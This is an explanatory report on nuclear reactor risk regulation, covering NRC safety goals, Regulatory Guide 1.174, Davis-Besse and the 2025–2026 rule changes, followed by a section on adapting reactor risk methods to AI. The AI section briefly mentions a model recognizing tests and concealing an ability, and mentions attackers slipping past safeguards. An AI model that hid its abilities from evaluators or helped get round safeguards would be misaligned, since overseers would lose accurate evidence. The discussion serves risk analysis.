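Switzerland has the two-level structure that the ACRS proposed in 1980, and sets its limit in law. Britain also uses two levels, but its regulator treats them as targets that inform decisions. New British plants should meet at least the upper level, and the regulator generally does not press for improvements once risk is below the lower level, the objective. The Netherlands limits the frequency of accidents that kill many people at once, and requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times rarer. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria.

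A formal limit is easier for the public to understand and harder for a regulator to ignore. But it also gives plant owners a stronger reason to produce a favorable calculation, and changing the earthquake model can more than double the calculated risk. Limits therefore work best where the regulator can check the owner's risk assessment in detail.

For new designs, the American goals have moved closer to being limits. In 2020 the commission said its policy on the safety goals provided "an acceptable minimum safety standard for new reactors". That year the NRC also endorsed, with clarifications, an industry method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. Under this method, the combined risk from all the accidents considered "shall not exceed" the two health objectives. The method also plots groups of accidents on a chart of frequency against dose, much like Farmer's, though the NRC cautioned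 that the line on the chart was not a regulatory limit.

Core damage frequency may not be a useful measure for a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that the NRC's new optional licensing rule, Part 53, instead calls for "comprehensive risk metrics" that the agency finds acceptable. The agency left the details to guidance and published a draft for comment, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

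### The 2026 radiation proposal and the cancer objective

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to stop requiring its licensees to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) reported that the existing dose limits would stay, including 100 millirem (a tenth of a rem) a year for members of the public. Protective measures for workers would become stricter as their doses approached the limit. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal, especially new standards for radioactive emissions, could allow doses to rise, though still below the limit. The NRC said in July that it expected to finish the rule within months. In late August, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old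 radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) still described the change as coming.

The proposal matters for the cancer objective because that objective covers normal operation as well as accidents. The commission has not required plants to check routine emissions against the objective, on the grounds that other rules keep those emissions small. One of those rules is a design guideline of 5 millirem a year, which the commission adopted to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

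A common estimate is that each rem adds about 5 in 10,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer. At that rate, 5 millirem a year adds about 2.5 in a million, close to the cancer objective, while 100 millirem adds 50 in a million, or 25 times the objective. The objective applies to the average person within 10 miles, who would receive much less than the most exposed neighbor. The NRC also expects actual doses to stay far below the dose limit, but the limit alone does not ensure that a plant meets the objective. If the final rule loosens the emission standards, the NRC will need to check routine emissions instead of assuming they are negligible.

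A different view of how low doses cause cancer would bring a larger change. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that the requirement to keep reducing doses rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even a small dose adds a proportionate risk. Below a few hundred millirem, researchers struggle to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. Dropping the requirement would not by itself change the model analysts use for accidents, but the NRC could later change that too.

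If an accident gave 100,000 people one rem each, the linear model would predict about 50 cancer deaths. A model that assumes no harm below 5 rem would predict none, so the plant would appear to meet the cancer objective more easily without being any safer. Results for the early-death objective would hardly change, because those deaths require much higher doses. Most plants already meet the cancer objective in the NRC's calculations, so the main effect would be on backfits. At the 1983 draft's value of $1,000 per person-rem, avoiding the accident's doses is worth $100 million. If the NRC stopped counting doses below 5 rem, avoiding them would be worth nothing, and fewer safety improvements would pass the cost test.

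## Decisions where the kinds of evidence disagreed

Cost tests rely on calculated risk, which can conflict with the engineering rules and with events at real plants. For example, a second barrier may barely reduce the calculated risk, even though the rules require it and a recent near miss suggests that the calculation left something out. The NRC has no formula for settling such conflicts. It has had a general policy on risk calculations since 1995 and a guide to using them in licensing decisions since 1998.

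### The 1995 policy

The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) committed the agency to using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) more in all its work, as far as the methods and data would support it. PRA was to complement the deterministic rules and support defense in depth. Plant owners still had to obey each existing rule until the NRC changed it.

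The policy also let the NRC use findings from PRA to remove "unnecessary conservatism", which made the method more popular with plant owners. Until then, according to the NRC, the agency had used them to add requirements. During the public comment period, one commenter complained that the draft leaned toward deregulation, and another feared that it would add a new layer of regulation.

The commission argued that uncertainty was no reason to avoid probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), because PRA exposed gaps in knowledge that already existed. The people who wrote the older rules had faced the same gaps and covered them with requirements they hoped were pessimistic enough. This is a good answer to anyone who trusts the older rules because they have no stated uncertainty, but it does not show that a particular calculation is good enough to act on. The commission conceded that analysts could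 not yet properly model how management affects safety or how operators' mistakes make an accident worse. That April it had also decided that the individual plant examinations were not a complete basis for risk-based decisions.

### Regulatory Guide 1.174

An owner who wants to test a valve less often, or to keep a generator out of service for longer, may need the NRC to amend the plant's license. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), which engineers call Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how an owner can use a PRA to support such a request. The change should satisfy five principles:

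1. It complies with current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defense in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the safety goals.
5. The owner monitors its effects.

Only the fourth principle comes with numbers.

| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | The NRC's usual response |
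|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Less than 0.1 | Considers the change, normally without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it only if the plant's totals are below 100 for core damage and 10 for large early release |
| More than 10 | More than 1 | Does not normally consider it |

*All figures are per million reactor-years. A change has to meet both sets of guidelines.*

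Suppose a plant with a core damage frequency of 60 per million requests a longer generator outage that would add 4. The NRC can consider the request because the total would be 64. It normally would not consider the same request from a plant that starts at 98, because the total would be 102. The staff prefer built-in equipment to procedures, whatever the calculation shows, so even at the first plant they might object if the owner planned to have operators connect a portable generator by hand to make up for the missing one.

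Small increases can also accumulate. Ten changes that each add 0.9 per million would all fall in the lowest band but add 9 per million together, so the staff are supposed to track the total. An owner may combine related changes in one request, but may not offset a higher risk from a fairly common accident, such as a burst steam generator tube, with a lower risk from a rare one, such as an earthquake.

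The staff describe the thresholds as "indicative" and deliberately blur the lines between the bands, because a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can be wrong in three ways. Its failure rates may be inaccurate, which analysts handle by using mean values. Its models may be wrong, for example about how pump seals behave without cooling, so the plant owner has to show that reasonable alternative models would not change the conclusion. It may also leave something out, and the NRC admits that it is "difficult (if not impossible)" to tell how much an omission matters.

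The staff considered a more generous policy that would have let owners drop any measure not needed for adequate protection if it either did little to reduce risk or cost more than it was worth. They rejected it because new safety problems kept emerging even in a mature industry, so they wanted plants to run at "a prudent margin above adequate protection". That was a sound response to the problem of omissions. But four of the five principles have no numerical test, so much depends on how firmly the staff apply them when the calculated risk looks low.

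### Two views of defense in depth

Defense in depth is the hardest principle to apply because nobody has defined how much of it is enough. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards took up the question in 1999, after regulators had used what the NRC describes as "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" to avoid changes that risk calculations seemed to support.

The committee sent the commission a paper, which Drouin and colleagues reprint in part, on what the structuralist and rationalist views would mean in practice. A structuralist would require a containment and an emergency plan however unlikely a core melt appears. A rationalist would set numerical targets, use a PRA to check whether the plant meets them, and require extra barriers only to make up for the uncertainty in the result.

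Two imaginary plants show what is at stake.

| | Plant with a containment | Plant without one |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated core melts | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in a million years |
| Chance that a melt causes a large release | 1 in 100 | Certain |
| Estimated large releases | 1 in a million years | 1 in a million years |
| Large releases if the analysts missed a sequence that melts the core once in 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 years | About 1 in 10,000 years |

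Suppose a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calculates the same risk for two plants, one with a containment and one without, but omits an accident sequence. A rationalist who fully trusted the PRA would treat the plants as equally safe. But the true risk would be twice the calculated risk at the plant with a containment and about 100 times the calculated risk at the other. This difference is the best argument for requiring barriers whatever risk the PRA calculates, although a containment would not help if the missing sequence also broke it.

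According to the paper, the rationalist view would eventually give regulation a stronger foundation. For the time being, the paper suggested a compromise, with structuralist requirements for the main lines of defense and rationalist reasoning for the details. The committee also wanted regulators to justify each extra measure in terms "as quantitative as possible". That is reasonable for a third pump, whose benefit an analyst can estimate, but harder for a containment, because a containment is most valuable against accidents the estimate leaves out.

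The committee returned to the subject in 2000 in the NRC's *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities*. It explained that the reactor rules followed the structuralist approach because they had developed without estimates of the uncertainty in core damage frequencies. It added that deciding which estimates are acceptable is a matter of policy, so better calculations alone would not settle the dispute.

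### Station blackout

The design rules required each plant to have both grid power and emergency generators, and the generators had to supply enough power even if one of them failed. The rules did not require a plant to survive a station blackout, the loss of both sources.

Operating records suggested that this was a serious gap. By the 1980s, a typical plant had lost outside power about once in ten years, usually for less than an hour, and emergency generators failed in roughly one attempt in 50. If both of a plant's generators fail together one time in 500, a rate that allows for common causes, the plant will have a blackout about once in 5,000 years. If batteries and steam-driven pumps can then keep the core covered for two hours, and one blackout in four lasts longer, the core will be damaged once in 20,000 years. If they can keep it covered for four hours, and only one blackout in ten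 lasts longer, the core will be damaged once in 50,000 years.

The NRC estimated that a rule on blackouts would reduce the core damage they cause from about 42 events per million reactor-years to 16. It expected the rule to cost the industry about $60 million and avoid about 145,000 person-rem of radiation exposure, or roughly $410 per person-rem. The NRC's usual limit was $1,000 per person-rem, so the rule passed the backfit test, which weighs the safety benefit of a new requirement for existing plants against its cost. The commission therefore did not have to declare that existing plants were inadequately protected.

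The NRC adopted the station blackout rule in June 1988. Each owner had to show that the plant could withstand a blackout of a specified length. That length depended on the number and reliability of the plant's backup generators, how often the plant was likely to lose outside power, and how quickly the power was likely to return. For most plants, the required length was four or eight hours.

The evidence for the station blackout rule was unusually good because plants had lost outside power often enough for analysts to count the events, and they tested their generators regularly. Only the estimates of the last steps toward core damage relied mainly on modeling and judgment. The operating record and the risk estimates agreed, and both contradicted the design rules' assumption that at least one of the two power sources, outside power or the generators, would always work.

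The record was much weaker on very long blackouts, which hardly ever happened. It covered ordinary storms and equipment faults, and could not show how often one flood would disable every source of power for days. After Fukushima, the NRC's task force recommended that every plant be able to last at least eight hours on its own and 72 hours with extra equipment and procedures. The order on mitigation strategies (EA-12-049) required owners to plan for an indefinite loss of power.

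### Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the NRC relied on a risk estimate when the rules and experience both supported more caution. Control rods enter the reactor vessel through metal tubes, called nozzles, in its lid. In early 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its nozzles. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure could eject the nozzle and cause a loss-of-coolant accident.

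In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refueling at the end of March. The staff drafted an order that would have closed the plant by December 31. In late November they dropped it, and the company agreed to shut down on February 16, 2002.

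The staff's estimate, which they explained fully in writing only a year later, multiplied two numbers. They put the chance of a nozzle failure at one in 50 per year and the chance that it would lead to core damage at 2.7 in 1,000:

1/50 × 2.7/1,000 = 54 per million per year

The increase in core damage frequency, 54 per million per year, amounts to a probability of about 7 in a million over the seven extra weeks. That annual rate is more than five times the largest increase the NRC would normally consider under Regulatory Guide 1.174. It raised the plant's total from about 66 per million per year to 120, above the guide's benchmark of 100. The staff could answer that the guide was meant for permanent changes and that this one would last only seven weeks.

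The other principles were harder to satisfy. The plant's license prohibited running with any leak through the wall of the reactor's pressure system, and operators of several plants of the same make had already found leaking nozzles. A leak would also mean that one of the main barriers had failed.

In March 2002 workers found that boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Over an area several inches across, only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick had been holding back more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The lining held and nobody was hurt. The NRC's precursor program later put the chance of core damage during the preceding year at about 6 in 1,000, more than 100 times the staff's estimate.

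The estimate was so far off mainly because it covered cracked nozzles but not corrosion of the lid. Workers had seen rust-colored deposits on the lid in 2000, and rust particles had been clogging air filters in the containment since 1999. Both warnings were in the plant's own records. An inspection would have settled the question and a calculation could not, so the uncertainty was a reason to inspect sooner.

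The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that concern about the company's finances had strongly influenced the decision. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant down. The NRC's chairman disputed the report. But the criticism about proof is persuasive, because the law requires reasonable assurance that a plant is safe, and the staff lacked that assurance for a lid that nobody had properly inspected.

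### Filtered vents

The staff argued for filtered vents on the basis of defense in depth, although the calculations weighed against them. Mark I and Mark II containments are compact, so steam and hydrogen can quickly raise the pressure inside. A vent can release the gas before the containment breaks, but after a core melt it also releases radioactive material. A filter on the vent would trap most of the radioactive particles. Several European countries had installed these filters after Chernobyl.

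In November 2012 the NRC's staff recommended filtered vents for the 31 American reactors with these containments, at a cost of about $15 million each. The vents' calculated benefits did not cover that cost, but the staff argued that they were still justified because the containments were weak in a severe accident and a cost-benefit calculation could not capture the full value of another barrier.

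The calculation depends heavily on how often cores melt. For a reactor with 25 years left to run, the table shows how much harm a filter would have to prevent in each core melt to be worth $15 million.

| Core melt frequency | Chance of a melt in 25 years | Harm the filter must prevent per melt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 reactor-years | 0.05 percent | $30 billion |
| 1 in 5,000 reactor-years | 0.5 percent | $3 billion |

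The lower frequency is typical of risk assessments, and the higher one is close to the world's record of one melted core in about 4,200 reactor-years. Fukushima cost Japan well over $100 billion, so $3 billion seems easy to reach and even $30 billion is conceivable. But a filter helps only if the radioactive material leaves through the vent, and at Fukushima much of it leaked by other routes.

The ACRS supported the goal of reducing releases but did not insist on a filter. It called for a performance-based approach that would let owners choose how to meet the goal, and considered this a needed measure of defense in depth. In March 2013 the commission ordered vents that would keep working after core damage. It did not require filters, but told the staff to study filtering further as part of a possible rule. Under the resulting order, owners had to upgrade the vent from the part of the containment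 that holds a large pool of water, which traps some of the radioactive material. They then had to either add a vent from the drier part or show that they were unlikely to need one. All 17 sites complied by June 2019.

In August 2015 the commission stopped work on a rule and left the order in place. By then the staff had found that pumping water into a damaged containment would cool the molten fuel and keep much of the radioactive material inside, which reduced the benefit of a separate filter. They had also calculated that the cancer risk to people nearby was already far below the safety goal.

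The finding about water was a good reason to decline the filters, since owners could get much of the same protection for less money. The comparison with the safety goal was a weaker reason, because the main benefit of a filter is keeping land habitable, which the goal does not measure.

### The rules of 2025 and 2026

The NRC is now rewriting many of the regulations behind these decisions. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed what the NRC calls a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. The order also set an 18-month limit for deciding on applications for new reactors and called for cutting the ACRS to the minimum the law requires. These changes can affect how much evidence the agency asks for and how long the staff have to examine it, but the NRC must still find reasonable assurance of adequate protection because the order cannot change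 the Atomic Energy Act.

| Rule | Evidence of safety | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53, an optional route for new reactors | Analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience, together with overall measures of risk | In effect from April 29, 2026 |
| Part 57, for microreactors and others of similar risk | Includes earlier federal approval of a tested design | Proposed May 1, 2026 |
| Licensing, oversight and siting | Risk estimates in decisions about the changes that owners make themselves | Proposed July 2026 |
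| Reactor regulation overhaul | Earthquake requirements that depend more on risk | Proposed September 2026 |
| Designs approved by the Departments of Energy or War | The earlier approval, plus an account of what has changed | Final rule, October 2026 |

Part 53 moves furthest toward the rationalist view. The NRC was already preparing it before the executive order, and *NRC Retires Old Guide for Nuclear Decommissioning Plans*, a digest of recent notices, gives its effective date. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports new reactors, noted in 2024 that regulators had long considered overall risk measures among other factors, while the proposed rule would make them a licensing requirement. This gives designers more freedom, since a reactor without water or conventional fuel can meet a risk target more easily than rules written for other kinds of reactor. But a new design has no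 operating record, so its PRA is the hardest kind to check. The rule's requirement that a combination of analysis, tests and experience support each safety feature is therefore an important safeguard.

Part of the July proposal, the 553-page revision that Patel describes, would bring risk estimates into the process by which owners change their plants on their own initiative. Regulatory Guide 1.174 does not cover changes that owners may make without the NRC's review. If the final rule gives risk estimates more influence over those changes, owners will be judging their own calculations, and outsiders will find it harder to catch mistakes like the one at Davis-Besse.

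gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, lists the changes in the September proposal. They include more flexible staffing of control rooms and a new approach to setting requirements for existing plants. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal "maintains strong safety margins while eliminating unnecessary constraints". The change for existing plants could matter most for severe accidents. The blackout rule of 1988 reduced core damage frequency by an average of only 26 per million reactor-years, and a stricter test for new requirements might have blocked it.

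The October rule lets an applicant cite an approval from the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly Defense) as evidence that a design performs its safety functions. Under the executive order, the NRC should review only the risks from the new commercial use and should not revisit those the department has already addressed. The rule, however, still requires applicants to show that they comply with the NRC's regulations and to account for any changes, including changes in the site and its hazards. Under Part 53, they must also consider how the parts of the plant affect one another.

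A demonstration reactor can provide valuable evidence about physics, as LOFT did for emergency cooling. It can show, for example, that a core cools itself when the pumps stop, but it provides almost no evidence about rare failures. By the rule of three, two years without an accident at one reactor rules out only accident rates above about 1.5 a year. The Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power, so relying on its approvals partly restores the combination of promotion and regulation that Congress ended when it broke up the AEC.

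Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned in 2025 that the president's nuclear orders would compromise the NRC's independence and make a serious accident more likely. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports faster licensing, also raised concerns in its September 2026 *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. Its president, Judi Greenwald, praised many of that summer's proposals but said that the NRC "must put guardrails in place" to ensure adequate protection.

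Greenwald also asked the agency to publish what its staff send to the commissioners and how the commissioners vote. When the staff and the commission disagreed about filtered vents, the NRC released the staff's case for the filters and the commissioners' votes, including their reasons for rejecting it.

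## Reactor safety methods applied to AI

Researchers who study severe AI risks face a problem much like the AEC's in the 1960s. They worry that an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, or that its developers could lose control of it. They have no record of such disasters from which to estimate the odds, so several groups have borrowed methods from reactor safety.

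*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern the bomb, arms races or treaties, and these often conclude that nuclear institutions would not suit AI. An agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, would have to monitor software, which is much harder to track than uranium. Critics of the comparison add that AI has many ordinary uses, that private companies lead its development, and that people disagree about its risks. A smaller, newer group of works on safety regulation is more optimistic. Some propose that developers demonstrate in advance that risks stay below set limits, much as an applicant for a reactor license must prove the plant is safe.

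Hatz replies to the critics that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. That is a fair defense of studying nuclear history, but anyone who wants to use a reactor method on AI still has to check whether the method's technical assumptions hold.

### Risk assessment in wide bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes a procedure for applying PRA to general-purpose AI systems. Assessors start with a checklist covering the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They take one feature at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays the same, and look for harms this would make possible. They consider harms from competence, such as skillful hacking, as well as from mistakes.

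The next step is to write each scenario as a chain of causes. This can be done forward from an AI system's ability, as in an event tree, or backward from a harm, as in a fault tree. For example, a chain might run from skill at programming, to the discovery of a flaw in a utility's software, to a blackout.

Assessors then estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance that the system has the necessary ability, a one-in-ten chance that someone then misuses it, and a one-in-100 chance that the misuse causes a blackout. The whole scenario has a probability of one in 2,000. Assessors record this as one of nine likelihood levels, from better than one in ten to less than one in a trillion, rather than as a precise figure. They also choose one of six severity levels, from minor harm to global catastrophe. A table converts each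 pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest well-justified estimate. A spreadsheet then produces a log of the assumptions behind every score and a report card showing the highest risk level for each group of features.

Reporting the highest level keeps the worst scenario visible, but reactor analysts add the frequencies of all the accident sequences together. Suppose assessors find 20 independent scenarios, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of the same severe harm. The report card shows the level for one in 1,000, although the chance that at least one scenario happens is about 2 percent. Regulators could use the card to decide what to examine first, but they could not compare it with a limit on total risk.

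A common objection to PRA for AI is that an AI system has no parts like a reactor's pumps, whose failure rates are stable enough to measure. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that this is true of modern AI systems, and they liken the task to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself. They therefore rely on wide bands and written reasons. This makes the guesses easier to check, but it does not ensure that the bands are wide enough. The Lewis committee's main complaint about the Reactor Safety Study was that its bands were too narrow. In 2025 users were only starting to test the spreadsheet, and its designers left it to future studies to show whether different teams would rate the same system alike.

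### Nine experts on ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected yearly damage from each of nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. It first estimates these factors for a world without useful AI, then estimates how they would change if attackers had an AI model able to complete particular tasks in two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

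In one scenario, criminals used ransomware to lock or steal small businesses' data and demand payment. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed one another's estimates and answered again. The NUREG-1150 panels had avoided such discussion for fear that experts would conform to one another's views.

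A full set could require 50 such answers from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the human experts. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total damage from AI than the model did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

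In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of October 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, they appeared to lower it. The researchers attribute the apparent decrease partly to the AI estimator's reasoning that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in its answers. The estimator often gave narrower ranges than the no-AI estimates, which removed the rare high values that pull up a mean. The Livermore earthquake study had also shown how sensitive a mean is to high values, when one expert's high estimates dominated the average.

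The human experts' estimates also had weaknesses. Experts whose answers are far from everyone else's should usually be less certain, but the correlation between distance and stated uncertainty averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert, asked how much AI would raise a factor, gave a figure a third as large as the one for a world without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The study is more useful for locating disagreement, since the experts differed far more about how many people would attack and how much damage they would do than about whether an attack would succeed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modeling for the most capable AI systems as "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

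### A short event tree

The ransomware scenario also shows where data are lacking. The first four values below come from Murray and colleagues, and the last three are illustrative.

| Branch | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that make this kind of attack | 10 (range 1 to 40) | Part data, part guess |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (range 75 to 500) | Mostly guess |
| An attempt succeeds without AI | 1 in 10 | Mostly guess |
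| The victim of a successful attack pays | 3 in 10 | Some data |
| A group tries to use a certain AI model | 1 in 2 | Guess |
| The model's safeguards fail to stop it | 1 in 5 | Guess, though testing could inform it |
| An attempt succeeds with the model's help | 15 in 100 | Guess |

Without AI, the ten groups make 2,000 attempts a year, of which 200 succeed and 60 end with the victim paying. Groups that try to use the model make 1,000 of those attempts, and they get past its safeguards in 200. Using the model raises the number of successes among those 200 from 20 to 30, so it causes ten more successful attacks and three more payments a year.

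Now suppose the safeguards stop nobody and the model also lets its users make twice as many attempts. They make 2,000 attempts and succeed 300 times instead of 100, so the model causes 200 extra successful attacks, 20 times the earlier figure. No data rule out either set of assumptions. Murray and colleagues left out the safeguards branch and assumed that attackers had full access, because determined people could still get around leading models' safeguards.

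Even the values based on some data are uncertain. To estimate the number of groups, the researchers started with about 700 criminals or gangs who use other people's ransomware and multiplied that number by fractions for size, target and method. Some of the fractions came from industry reports, and at least one was an assumption. Failed attacks leave few public records, so the researchers estimated the number of attempts from a group's workload (150 a year), its known successes (350) and the income it would need (400). The last two figures already assume that one attempt in ten succeeds, so the estimates for attempts and the success rate are not independent.

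Ransomware is also a favorable case because it is a common crime. Murray and colleagues point out that for an attack nobody has yet made, the numbers of attackers and attempts both start at zero, so estimating how much AI multiplies them doesn't help. Reactor analysts could estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented accident from failures that happened every year. Doing the same for AI would require good records of attacks that got only partway.

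### Linked steps, shared failures and adversaries

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) took inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study and drew on a workshop of 22 experts. It reports that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent. That assumption is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at hiding it. If an AI model has an even chance of completing each of an attack's four steps, it completes all four one time in 16 when the steps are independent, but could do so as often as one time in two when they all depend on the same skill.

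Analysts can allow for these links, but a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs to consider. Murray and colleagues partly addressed this by asking for the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded, and by tying the steps to the same test scores.

Safeguards can share causes of failure too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the hopeful case, in which two protections that each fail one time in ten fail together only one time in 100. That requires independence. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, gives a general formula for the effect of a common cause, which dominated the risk in the earlier example of two reactor pumps:

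Chance that both fail = c + (1 − c) × a × b

Here c is the chance of a cause that defeats both protections, and a and b are the chances that each fails when no such cause is present. Suppose half of each protection's failures come from a shared cause, so c is 0.05. Then a and b are each about 0.053, and both protections fail about one time in 19. A shared cause could be a cleverly worded request that gets past both an AI model's training and a filter built from the same model.

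As with reactor pumps, the remedy is to use protections that work in different ways. A developer could combine a filter on the model's answers with checks on who the user is. Suppliers of dangerous biological materials could screen their customers, which would help even if every safeguard inside the AI system failed.

Reactor safety methods help less against intelligent adversaries, since the NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals. If a safeguard stops 99 attempts in 100 and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through, and can then tell others how. Jackson and colleagues suggest simulating how attackers and defenders respond to each other, though this adds further uncertain inputs. Another approach is to assume that a determined attacker exists, as the AEC assumed a broken pipe, and check whether the defenses hold.

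Reactors also keep roughly the same design for decades, while AI developers replace their models within months. Because Murray and colleagues tied their estimates to test scores, an analyst can look up the estimate for a new model without assembling another panel. This stops working once models complete every task in the test. In May 2024 a leading model, GPT-4o, solved about an eighth of the Cybench tasks, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half. Participants in the 2026 workshop doubted that risk modelers had the resources to keep up.

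### Arguments that a model lacks an ability

The AEC avoided estimating probabilities by assuming a bad accident and checking that the plant could contain it. Some AI researchers similarly avoid estimating probabilities by arguing that a model could not cause a particular harm however hard someone tried to misuse it. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have sketched such an argument for cyberattacks.

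Analysts identify a task for which an attacker would need the model's help, then build a test no harder than that task. If the model fails the test even with good tools and skilled prompting, they conclude that it could not do the real task. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors use this argument to lower a likelihood score.

The argument is attractive because removing one necessary step stops the whole sequence, so nobody has to estimate how likely the other steps are. But a model can fail a test and still have the ability being tested. If a model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts on average, a tester who tries 60 times has a 94 percent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one.

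Regulators mistakenly assumed that a plant able to survive the largest pipe break could survive smaller ones. Inability arguments can also contain this kind of mistake, because a model that cannot carry out a sophisticated attack may still do harm by helping many people with simple ones. Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of 2025 increased expected damage most for phishing (sending fraudulent messages) by amateur hackers.

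Another objection is that a model, unlike a pump, may recognize a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. If it conceals an ability whenever it recognizes a test, repeating the test 1,000 times adds almost no evidence that the ability is absent. Testers can make their tests more realistic, examine the model's internal workings and monitor it after release. But realistic tests help only if the model cannot distinguish them from ordinary use, and monitoring may reveal the ability only after someone has used it.

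Reactor engineers could also calculate how much radioactive material a core contained, and no accident could release more than that. AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating the most harm an AI system could cause, because the harm depends on what people and other computers do with its output. Some scenarios have physical limits, such as the need for laboratory equipment, and an analyst can use these to bound the harm in each of those scenarios. These limits do not bound the total harm, because other scenarios may not need the equipment.

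### Limits on risk

Leading AI companies mostly set thresholds for abilities, promising stronger protections if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. Jackson and colleagues object that common wording, such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, is too vague to enforce consistently, and that an ability is only a source of risk. They describe an earlier proposal by Jackson and others to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyberattack would exceed a set level of harm. The estimate would come from a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. Crossing the threshold would trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

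Murray and colleagues suggest limits on expected harm, which is simpler but doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare disasters. An AI system that causes $100 million of damage every year has the same expected harm as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion. The researchers acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount.

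Either kind of limit would be even harder to check against experience than the NRC's safety goals. A hundred reactors provide 100 reactor-years of evidence every year, but each year provides only one year of evidence about a worldwide AI catastrophe, because there is only one world to observe. By the rule of three, ten years without such a catastrophe would show only that its yearly chance was below about 30 percent.

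Regulators would therefore depend on risk models, and Jackson and colleagues warn that many current models may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a few of a vast number of scenarios. Such an estimate can show that a system exceeds a risk limit, but not that it meets one. It can still help in choosing between safeguards if several different models rank them in the same order.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that the nuclear industry combines probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) with deterministic analysis. An equivalent for AI would require firm guarantees against a few unacceptable outcomes and use probability estimates for the rest. But the strongest guarantee available today is usually an argument that the model is unable to cause the outcome, which stops holding once the model improves enough to do so.

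### Safety cases and "paper safety"

A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can combine these different kinds of evidence. Its main claim might be that releasing a certain AI model will not cause a catastrophe. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones and explains why the evidence supports each. For example, the developer might claim that the model cannot plan a certain attack and that its safeguards would stop another.

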